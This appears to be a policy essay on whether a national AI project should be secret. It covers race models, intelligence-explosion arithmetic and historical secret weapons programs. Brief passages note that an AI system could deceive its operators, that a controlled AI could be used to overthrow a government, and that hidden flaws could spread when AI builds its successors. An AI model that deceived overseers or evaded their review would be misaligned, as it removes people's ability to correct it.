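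*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that China would see an American attempt at superintelligence as a threat whether it succeeded or failed. The United States could use a system it controlled to dominate China, and a system it lost control of would endanger everyone. China would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, first by hacking it and in the extreme case by attacking its data centers, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese project. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and recommends that governments stabilize it rather than try to escape it.

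Their argument requires that China be able to detect the project and attack it. The specialists whom Harris and Harris consulted agreed that China could detect it, since nobody can hide the power consumption. Whether China could attack it is less certain, because SL5 security and guarded data centers would make the project much harder to hack, and bombing a data center in the United States would risk a war. Strong security might therefore deter sabotage, but it might also persuade a rival to act early, while it still could.

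Harris and Harris accept that rivals would respond, and think the equilibrium Hendrycks describes is possible but perhaps unstable. They argue that sabotage is just as likely if private companies continue alone, since China would care more about the capability than about who owned it. They also argue that China already treats AI as a national priority, so a government project could hardly make it try much harder. They also want the United States to actively delay Chinese progress, which they admit risks escalation.

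These arguments depend on what China would do anyway. If it is already racing as hard as it can, as both Kokotajlo and the Harris brothers believe, then neither announcing a milestone nor founding a government project would provoke much more effort. Kokotajlo takes this as a reason to be open, and the brothers take it as a reason to build the project. If China is still holding back, a declared Manhattan Project might convince it to race. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the Chinese government probably didn't yet take AGI fully seriously, and counted this as the saving grace for American security. He wanted to secure the companies before China's spies made a maximum effort, but a large and visible government project would be one of the surest ways to prompt that effort.

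## What race models and simulation games say about hiding capabilities

Many arguments about secrecy depend on what developers would do if they knew how close their rivals were. Researchers have studied this with game theory, which works out how each side would act if it pursued its own interests and expected the others to do the same. They have also asked people to play out races. The simplest formal model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Its formulas give secrecy much weaker support than people sometimes suggest when they cite its finding that information makes a race more dangerous.

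### The basic race

Each team in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a catastrophe. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. It ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a catastrophe.

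Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one leads by D. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but if it is too careful, the follower can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety level. To overtake, the follower has to reduce its own safety to just under s − D, which is also roughly its expected payoff. The two payoffs are equal when s = D/e, so that is the safest level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If D is larger than e, the leader can choose complete safety.

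With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. To win, the follower would have to lower its own safety level to 0.4, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.4, the same as it gets by losing. If the follower then steals enough to cut the lead to 0.1 and the leader stays at 0.8, the follower can win with a safety level of almost 0.7. That is better for the follower than losing, so the leader has to go down to 0.2. The theft raises the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 80%, although neither team's attitude to risk has changed.

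This is the starkest form of Aschenbrenner's argument about theft. It doesn't show that a project should also hide what its systems can do, because disclosing a capability, unlike theft, may inform a rival without making it more capable.

### Why information can raise risk

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; and everyone knows everything. They assumed that capabilities are random, with every value between zero and some maximum equally likely. A higher maximum means that skill matters more, compared with what a team can gain by cutting corners. These are the probabilities of catastrophe that their formulas give for two teams:

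| Enmity | Range of capabilities | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

With enmity at 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, two teams that know neither team's capability both choose a safety level of 0.5. Cutting safety by 0.1 would raise a team's chance of winning by about ten percentage points, and at 0.5 that gain no longer justifies the extra risk. When both capabilities are public, the safety level equals the gap between them. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, so average safety falls to 1/3 and the risk of disaster rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Most of the added risk comes from teams that discover they are nearly level, because each can win with a small cut in safety and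 the other has to match it.

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. The stronger team still wins, so the winner is very unsafe only when both teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the winner can be unsafe whenever the teams are close in capability. If the range of capabilities is wide, the teams are less likely to both be weak than to be close together, so private knowledge is safer. If the range is narrow and enmity between the teams is moderate, public knowledge is safer.

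Classification can't produce the kind of ignorance that is safest in the model's best-known result. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were nearly that ignorant, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. A secret project today tests its own systems and knows fairly well what they can do. It can hide its results only from others, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. In those columns, secrecy makes no difference in one case, raises the risk by 14 percentage points in another, and lowers it by 4 to 8 points in the other two.

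The model supports merging teams more clearly. With enmity at 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 83% with five teams and 67% with two, whether capabilities are private or public. The exception is when capabilities are private and skill matters much more than cutting corners, because more teams then make a weak winner less likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

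Armstrong and colleagues also noted in passing that secrecy could make it harder for teams to build enough trust to reach an agreement. The teams in their model each make one choice and can't negotiate, so the model couldn't include this effect. Later models that let rivals respond to each other over time suggest the effect is important.

### When luck matters

In the basic race, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the result depend partly on luck. Their model includes a decisiveness parameter, which sets how reliably a better score produces a win. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins half the time if decisiveness is 0, 73% of the time if it is 5, and 88% of the time if it is 10. In the basic race, decisiveness is infinite.

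In the model, public capabilities are safer than private ones unless the race is highly decisive. With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, private capabilities become safer when decisiveness rises above about 6. At that level, a competitor with a score 0.2 higher than its rival's wins about 77% of the time.

Luck improves safety most when capabilities are public, because it gives close rivals much less reason to cut corners. If a small cut in safety barely changes who wins, neither has to match the other's cuts. Teams that are far behind can also see that they have little to gain by competing. When capabilities are private, a weak team can't tell whether its rival is strong or weak, so it keeps taking risks. In this model, complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

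The paper illustrates the harm of private capabilities with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their production of intercontinental missiles, presumably hoping that the Americans would give up. But the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the United States hurried to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The paper's example of the opposite effect is Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched publicly in 1957. The launch showed the Americans that they were close behind and set off the space race.

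These cases make the mechanism plausible, but they hardly test it. One example was chosen for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private capabilities. The missile case also shows a country building more weapons, which isn't the same as skipping safety checks on each one.

If the model is right, developers should disclose their capabilities early in a race, when nobody knows which research will work. Disclosure becomes dangerous near the end, when progress is predictable and a small advantage decides the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as progress became more predictable. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 they could forecast fairly accurately when they would finish.

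Decisiveness is hard to estimate for AI. It is probably high if progress is as predictable as one of Kokotajlo's commenters thought. It also depends on whether a small lead would grow once AI did the research, which is a question for growth models.

### Whether a close race is the dangerous one

In both of these models, a narrow lead is a source of danger when rivals know each other's position. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, identifies conditions in which a narrower lead makes everyone safer. In its model, two states learn about a technology over several rounds, and each can see how much the other knows. In every round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

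When enmity is high, a state that is behind but has a reasonable chance of winning may deploy its best version despite the risk, because it expects to lose otherwise. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it now understands, so it becomes more careful. In one of the paper's worked examples, deploying the best available version causes a disaster 11% of the time, compared with 1% for a version one step below the state's knowledge. When enmity is moderate or the weaker state is too far behind to win, it doesn't deploy a risky version until it has caught up, so catching up raises the risk.

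By this reasoning, espionage could make a race safer by turning a desperate rival into a confident one. A partial theft could be worse than a complete one if it gave a hopeless rival just enough capability to gamble. Stafford and colleagues expect mixed effects if great powers could no longer keep secrets from each other. Close rivals might take fewer risks than a frustrated follower would, but some harmless followers would become dangerous. A state with a temporary lead might also hurry to use it before others caught up.

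I would not expect the reassuring result to carry over easily to stolen model weights.

In the model, a state that catches up is safer because it understands the technology better. A thief who copies the weights gets the system's performance but not the developer's experience of how it fails.

### Whether rivals could agree to slow down

Developers may also want to slow down together, and secrecy affects whether they can trust each other to do it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow their progress so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. As long as the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both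 firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

The firms race if the risk is low, while keeping to the pace of safety research is stable if the risk is high enough. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible, and a firm keeps to the safe pace partly because it expects that cheating would lead its rival to start racing, a threat that works only if the rival notices the cheating.

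To study secrecy, the economists added a fixed delay between when a firm develops a capability internally and when its rival sees it. At intermediate risk, the firms can keep to the safe pace only if the delay is short enough. At low risk they race however short the delay is, and at high risk they can cooperate even if it is long.

The following calculation applies the formula for cheating to the profit figures from one of the paper's examples, assuming a constant disaster rate of 0.9 whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research. Keeping to the safe pace is worth 0.400 to each firm. A firm that cheats openly gets only 0.345, so it has no reason to cheat. One unit of time is how long a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. A firm that hides its cheating for half a unit of time gets 0.395, which is still slightly too little. If it hides the cheating for a whole unit, it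 gets 0.410, and cooperation breaks down.

Kokotajlo thinks companies wait months before announcing a capability, which is roughly this kind of delay, and a classified project could make the delay much longer. But the firms in the model only need to see how capable their rivals are, so they could cooperate while keeping their weights and training methods secret.

The model assumes that a hidden system earns no profit and creates no risk until the firm deploys it. This simplification matters here because it rules out accidents with systems that people use only internally, which critics of secret projects worry about.

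*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models a race in which a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If the rival usually learns quickly, both firms eventually stop. If the delay is usually too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stopped alone would fall behind while its rival continued to create danger for both, so each prefers to continue.

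Faster detection doesn't always help, though. When firms are moderately confident that their rivals are rational, it can tempt each of them to wait until the other has stopped. An agreement to stop early can therefore collapse as detection gets faster, and hold again only when detection is faster still. Partly effective verification might then be worse than none, which would be a problem for introducing openness gradually.

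### What people do when they play

The models assume that players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people choose between safe and unsafe development. Participants responded to their opponent's previous actions and to their own position in the race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This fits the formal models' prediction that weak or frustrated teams gamble.

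The experiment bears on secrecy only indirectly. If people take more risks when they believe they are behind, hiding a lead could keep a rival calm. But a rival who knows that something is hidden may imagine a larger lead than exists, as the US Air Force did with Soviet missiles. Participants in an experiment also don't face a real catastrophe, and they have no staff to tell them they are making a mistake.

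Simulation games give players more freedom. In Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of governments and technology companies during a fictional race to advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

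These observations are compatible with both sides of the argument about secrecy, since players learn to value security when they lose their lead to hackers and openness when they can't check a rival's promises. Facilitators' impressions also can't isolate the effect of a secret project. That would require running otherwise similar games with and without one, and even then the designers' rules would partly determine the result. If the rules make hacking easy, for example, cybersecurity will seem important.

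Games are probably most useful for discovering moves that a modeler didn't think of. They can't show how likely those moves are in reality. The formal models can't either, because nobody has measured the enmity between the United States and China or the decisiveness of AI research on the scales those models use.

### What the basic race leaves out

In the basic race, a team that chooses a safety level of 0.8 actually gets a system that is safe 80% of the time. Kokotajlo mainly worries that a small secret group would think it had 0.8 when it had much less. The model can't represent a mistake that only an outsider would catch, but it is easy to see how such a mistake would change the numbers.

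Suppose again that enmity is 0.5 and that secrecy preserves a lead of 0.4, so the leader aims for a safety level of 0.8. If its staff miss flaws that outsiders would have found, and these flaws reduce safety by a quarter, the system is safe only 60% of the time. Openness that found the flaws but cut the lead to 0.3 would give the same 60%. In this example, secrecy is safer only if openness would shrink the lead by more than a quarter. The dispute between Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo depends on how much safety is lost to missed flaws and how much of the lead is lost to openness, and nobody has good estimates of either.

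Espionage in the basic race is also symmetrical, because either both teams know each other's capability or neither does. But Harris and Harris describe a situation in which China sees into American companies and the American government doesn't. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, an American team that has a capability of 0.6 and believes its secrets are safe chooses a safety level of 0.4. A Chinese team with a capability of 0.5 would ordinarily choose 0.33 and lose. If it has spied on the Americans, it knows it can win by lowering its safety level to just under 0.3, and it prefers to do so. The spying changes the winner and raises the risk of catastrophe from 60% to 70%.

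But one-sided spying can also make a race safer if the team that spies is ahead. If the Chinese team's capability were 0.8, it would ordinarily choose a safety level of 0.53. Once it knew how weak the Americans were, it could raise that to almost 0.6 and still win. These figures assume that the Americans don't suspect the spying. If they did, they would choose differently.

In the basic race model, teams also cannot share safety research. If a leader published a method that made every system safer and slowed no one down, everyone's risk could fall without changing who was ahead. But Stafford and colleagues warn that making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can persuade states to deploy it when they would otherwise have waited. In their model, a small safety improvement can therefore raise the total risk, although a large enough one lowers it.

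Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue a particular kind of technology. The pact needs no outside authority to enforce it, but when the rewards of being first are high, whether it can work depends on how far ahead the leader is. A leader that classified all its discoveries could not offer such a pact.

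Finally, the developers are the only players in the basic race. A team whose AI obeys it perfectly gets the full payoff of 1, even if the team then uses the AI to overthrow its own government. The model therefore leaves out any benefit from letting legislators, courts or voters see what a project is doing.

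## Whether AI that speeds up AI research strengthens the case for secrecy

Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project depends heavily on how fast AI will improve. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that a developer whose AI systems could do the work of AI researchers might soon run about 100 million of them. These systems could find improvements in a year or less that would have taken human researchers a decade. At the rate he assumed, a decade of better methods is equivalent to a hundred-thousandfold increase in computing power. He compared this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from a system as good as an expert researcher.

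He thought this estimate was conservative, because it assumes that a million times more research effort would speed up progress only tenfold. It also requires AI to automate only one job, which people already do entirely on computers. He expected the speedup to grow gradually, on a rough schedule of 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, at least three times the next year, and ten times or more the year after that.

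This is why Aschenbrenner, in *The Project*, expected ordinary regulation to be too slow. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly expects events to move faster than human institutions can handle, with no time for long deliberation or trial and error. But Forethought concludes that society should prepare in advance, which is hard to do if only the people inside a project know how far it has progressed. So even if Aschenbrenner is right about the speed, that alone does not justify secrecy.

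### Whether progress would keep accelerating

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. That is true only if each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. More capable AI systems do research faster, but researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the problem with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Suppose two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down although the workforce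 keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the doublings keep getting faster. In theory, the software becomes infinitely efficient after eight months, though in reality some limit would stop it first.

The model represents this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but the workforce has also doubled, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 (at r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last) and slows down if r is below 1 (at r = 0.7, it takes 1.35 times as long).

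Eth and Davidson assume, for illustration, that the first doubling takes a month. At r = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. At r = 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which still makes the software about 30 times better in a bit under a year. They consider this loosely comparable to the rate at which the best systems improve today with the help of growing computing power. So even if each doubling takes longer than the last, the result could be a year of rapid change, starting from systems that are already very capable.

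Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has estimated r for several kinds of software by comparing gains in efficiency with the growth in research. The table's last column shows the result of applying the formula to Epoch's central estimates, as Eth and Davidson report them.

| Kind of software | Estimate of r | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 times |
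| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | 0.94 times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 times |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 | 0.77 times |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | 0.61 times |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these because it uses the same basic technology as today's language models, but its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which covers both outcomes. Epoch measured research effort by counting researchers who published papers, and their average quality may have changed. Eth and Davidson raise the estimates to allow for improvements after a model's initial training and for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. Their best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. Aschenbrenner's rough calculation gives about 2, since he thought methods had improved a hundredfold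 in four years while research effort at a leading company had grown perhaps tenfold.

### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

All of these estimates come from years when researchers had more and more computing power for experiments, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added computing power. In a software-only explosion, the number of AI researchers would multiply while the hardware stayed the same. Eth and Davidson therefore reduce their best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2. At the lower end, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the upper end, about 0.71 times as long. Their model doesn't establish which is more likely.

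Aschenbrenner took the best version of this objection from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the companies make most of the progress on frontier methods. Bradbury argued that the academics would contribute more if adding researchers were enough, and that they don't because they lack computers. Aschenbrenner replied that many of them work on the wrong problems and don't know what the companies have already learned. That is plausible, but it is also a result of secrecy, because companies made it harder for outsiders to contribute when they stopped publishing their methods. The same presumably applies to safety research.

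Automated researchers might also use computing power more efficiently. Aschenbrenner's colleagues at AI companies thought that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Researchers can also learn a lot from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Each gain in efficiency also reduces the computing power needed for later experiments, unless the only experiments worth running are on models near the frontier, which keep getting larger.

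These replies are reasonable, but nobody has tested them at the scale that matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews an inconclusive attempt to measure how well research labor can replace experimental computing power. It also cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments, which suggests the company considered experiments very valuable. A developer that suddenly had a million AI researchers might not have enough computing power for most of them to run experiments.

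Training could be another delay, since a large run takes months. Aschenbrenner suggested that a project might do only one or a few large runs during the intelligence explosion and include many improvements in each. He called this "kind of scary" because a model could then be far more capable than the previous one. Outsiders who learn about capabilities from product releases might also see no progress for most of a year and then a very large jump.

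### What measurements in 2026 show

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, put the best available figures into a similar model to ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Unlike Eth and Davidson, they don't assume that AI already does all the research. In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is above 1.

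The first is the return to research, which is essentially r. They set it at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of methods both seem to have grown about threefold a year. The second is how many points a gain in efficiency adds to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability. On their figures, a threefold gain adds about seven points. The third is how much each point raises the productivity of AI research. For the loop to sustain itself, seven points must roughly triple productivity, which requires each point to raise it by about 15%.

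They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents became available, so seven points don't quite double it. They conclude that AI progress probably isn't in a self-sustaining acceleration yet. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out such an acceleration soon.

The 15% threshold depends on uncertain figures. One estimate cited in the paper is that AI methods improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using that figure in the same formula, with nothing else changed, would lower the threshold to about 7%, which the current 9% already exceeds. Another cited estimate, 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of frontier models, would raise the threshold to about 18%. The threshold also rises if research effort is growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used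 for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues don't know how large that share is.

The evidence on productivity is no stronger. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times. Anthropic also reported that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But people may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. On some AI research problems, recent models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but the models did badly at complex debugging.

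Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to its own systems, but that they have not reached full recursive self-improvement. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are based on ratings by its own models. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), outside researchers have begun to test Anthropic's claims, including that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company merges. They had publicly doubted that recursive self-improvement was imminent, and they conceded that they knew of no unbiased way to run such evaluations.

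The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Estimates of how quickly it doubles vary with the tasks and the period. METR's January 2026 figures implied a doubling about every three months since 2024, and Anthropic later estimated roughly four months. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because its test has too few long tasks, so the measure is least reliable for the most capable models, which would matter most in an intelligence explosion.

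A short doubling time also doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own development. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes rapid progress from self-acceleration with a number modeled on the reproduction number of a disease. If the number is above 1, the effect of each improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next. If it is below 1, the effect fades, though more productive researchers may still make rapid progress. The time horizon could therefore keep doubling every four months because companies buy more computers, even if the feedback loop is weak.

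*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* finds that automated research can overcome diminishing returns partly through a financial feedback loop, in which higher output funds more research. A private company would raise this money by selling products. A classified project that sold nothing would need government funding instead, which Aschenbrenner expects Congress to provide in the trillions.

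People who know the industry well disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he had reluctantly come to believe AI would automate AI research from end to end, and that the implications made him feel dwarfed. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI will become central to development, but that friction will grow as companies add more computers and AI agents, so progress will be closer to linear. A METR note (2026) by two of the economists' co-authors lists several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration early. It doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and says an extended, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

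The two camps could settle some of this with figures that companies already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside companies, the division of research spending between people and computing power, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They found no data on one important item, spending on the computing power that runs AI researchers. A government deciding whether to create a secret project needs these figures to know whether Aschenbrenner's premise is true. If it classified them before deciding, outside economists could not check its conclusion.

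### How far internal systems are ahead of public knowledge

Kokotajlo gave no data for his estimate that companies wait three to nine months before announcing a new capability, and the delay probably varies between companies. But even a rough estimate can illustrate how the effect of a delay depends on the pace of progress. If the length of tasks that AI systems can do doubles every four months, a three-month delay means that the best internal system can do tasks about 1.7 times (2^(3/4)) as long as the best publicly known system can, and a nine-month delay raises this to about 4.8 times (2^(9/4)).

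| Task length doubles every | Gap after a 3-month delay | Gap after a 9-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 2.4 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 512 times |

The bottom two rows are hypothetical. They show that if progress speeds up and companies keep announcing it the same way, public knowledge will fall much further behind. At the current pace, a regulator that learns about a model three months late has an outdated but roughly correct understanding of the company's systems. With monthly doublings, the same regulator would be writing rules for a system that could do an hour's work while the company was using one that could do a full day's work.

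The delay might also change, and Kokotajlo expects it to grow. It could shrink if developers had to train their systems on millions of customer interactions, which would be hard to conceal, but he doesn't expect that.

Economic statistics might not reveal the acceleration either. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" case in which AI gets much better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. Medicine, law and manufacturing might then look normal while research inside one company sped up. Such a spurt could also end quickly. If software already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. Outsiders would have trouble noticing the speedup, or telling whether it was a short spurt or the start of an explosion, unless the company told them.

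### What faster progress does to the value of a lead

Faster progress makes stolen model weights more valuable and disclosure delays more serious, because each month of lag becomes a larger gap in capability. If capability by this measure doubles every month, a rival three months behind has a system one-eighth as capable, and stealing the weights would close that gap at once.

How long a lead lasts depends on r. Suppose two developers go through the same explosion three months apart, and the first doubling takes each of them a month. At r = 1.2, the leader's software is about 11 times as efficient as the follower's when the follower starts, and 55 times as efficient three months later, because the leader's progress is accelerating. At r = 0.7, the leader's software is about five times as efficient when the follower starts, but the ratio falls to 2.6 after three more months and 1.7 after nine.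 The follower closes most of the gap without stealing anything, because the leader reaches the harder problems first.

The argument for protecting a lead gets much stronger if r stays above 1 on fixed hardware. If r is below 1, a developer can still use a temporary advantage, perhaps to hack a rival or to pause for safety work, but it has less reason to give up everything else to preserve that advantage. Existing estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

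The computing bottleneck also limits what a thief can do with stolen weights. A thief with few chips can run fewer copies and experiments than the developer, so if computing power limits research, the developer soon pulls ahead again and the thief has to keep stealing newer models. If AI systems doing research can make large gains on fixed hardware, the thief's shortage of chips matters less and a single theft can be enough. Eth and Davidson point out that such gains would also undermine the many policies that track or limit computing power. A government that expects a software-only explosion should therefore protect weights more strictly than one that expects chips to remain the bottleneck.

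Even with slow progress, a model's weights would deserve strong protection, because thieves could remove the safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. But the developer would have more time to improve its security, and one theft would be less likely to decide the race. Faster progress would also strengthen the case for protecting algorithmic secrets, because automated researchers would produce many of them and each would be more valuable in a close race.

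### Whether speed is a reason to hide capabilities and safety results

Publishing what a system can do might make rivals try harder. This worry is more serious when progress is fast, because a small lead is then more likely to decide who wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model, private capabilities are safer than public ones when the race is highly decisive. A developer that announced it had automated its research might frighten a rival into cutting corners or attacking its data centers. The risk of provoking rivals is probably the best argument for hiding capabilities during an intelligence explosion.

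The argument for secrecy holds only if the rival's spies don't learn of the progress anyway, and it leaves out what people at home would lose. If AI capability doubled every month, nine months of secrecy would leave Congress with almost no idea what the executive branch controlled.

Fist and colleagues, most of whose proposals concern automated AI research, would withhold details of breakthroughs that foreign companies don't have, and would let companies give some sensitive information only to the government. They think publishing general measurements of AI progress would hardly change the balance between the two countries, because frontier developers in both probably already understand those measurements well. This fits the arithmetic above. If a company states that AI now does half of its research, the public learns a great deal about the company's situation, but a rival can't use that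 statement to train a better model.

The statement might still help a little by confirming that a line of research works. The rival would have months to act on that if progress were slow, but if progress were very fast, the leader might have moved on before the rival could react. Faster progress makes a technical secret more valuable at first, but also makes it obsolete sooner. A project could therefore publish its capabilities after a short delay, if it measured the delay in doublings instead of months. If doublings took one month instead of four, a three-month delay would have to fall to about three weeks to leave the public no further behind.

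The case for hiding safety results is weaker, however fast AI research moves. Kokotajlo argues that the reasoning in a safety case wouldn't help China race faster. Some test results would reveal how to break a model's safeguards, and a project could reasonably withhold those until it had fixed the problem. But outside reviewers mostly need evidence about whether the system does what its developers intended.

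Fast progress makes that evidence more urgent. When a model does the research, it helps to choose the training data, write the code and run the tests for its successor, so a hidden flaw that might otherwise have stayed in one model may spread to systems that nobody has examined. Aschenbrenner himself expects that the first systems able to automate all of AI research will already be far better than people at some parts of it, such as coding, and concludes that developers will have to align systems that are superhuman in many areas before the intelligence explosion starts. The few dozen insiders Kokotajlo describes would have to judge work they couldn't fully follow, and their judgments would go out of date sooner.

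The reply is that outsiders would be even slower. If doublings took a few days, as in the later stages of the r = 3 example, a panel that needed a month to read a safety case would be reviewing a system the project had already replaced several times. Outside reviewers would then have to do their work before the project handed its research over to AI, or have continuous access to the internal systems. An ordinary clearance process would make this harder, since an expert who waited three months for permission might miss the whole period. Eth and Davidson recommend that developers put strong safeguards in place before automating their research and that someone monitor for early signs of acceleration. They also note that tracking an explosion would require continuing checks on companies' research progress and on their best internal models.

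When progress is slow, outsiders have time to find a flaw, the company has time to correct it, and a regulator's rules are still relevant when they take effect. The public also learns more from products, because the newest model on sale is closer to the best one inside the company. A project that hid its safety results under those conditions couldn't justify this by saying that progress was too fast for outsiders to help.

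## How secrecy affected safety in nuclear, biological and submarine programs

Governments have developed dangerous technology in secret many times since 1940, and historians can now read a good part of the files. These records allow a rough test of the arguments for and against a secret AI project, because the people who ran the earlier programs also had to keep rivals out while making sure that someone inside noticed when the technology was unsafe. Unlike a reactor or a submarine, however, an AI system could deceive its operators or be stolen by copying a file.

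### The Manhattan Project

Physicists were arguing about secrecy before the American government had a bomb program. In early 1939, Leo Szilard and his colleagues at Columbia University found that uranium releases extra neutrons when it splits, so a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard wanted to continue the research but stop publishing it, because Germany might use it. Situational Awareness quotes recollections in which the Danish physicist Niels Bohr replied that nobody would succeed in producing nuclear energy, and that secrecy must never enter physics. Szilard failed to stop publication at first, and a French team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie published similar results that spring.

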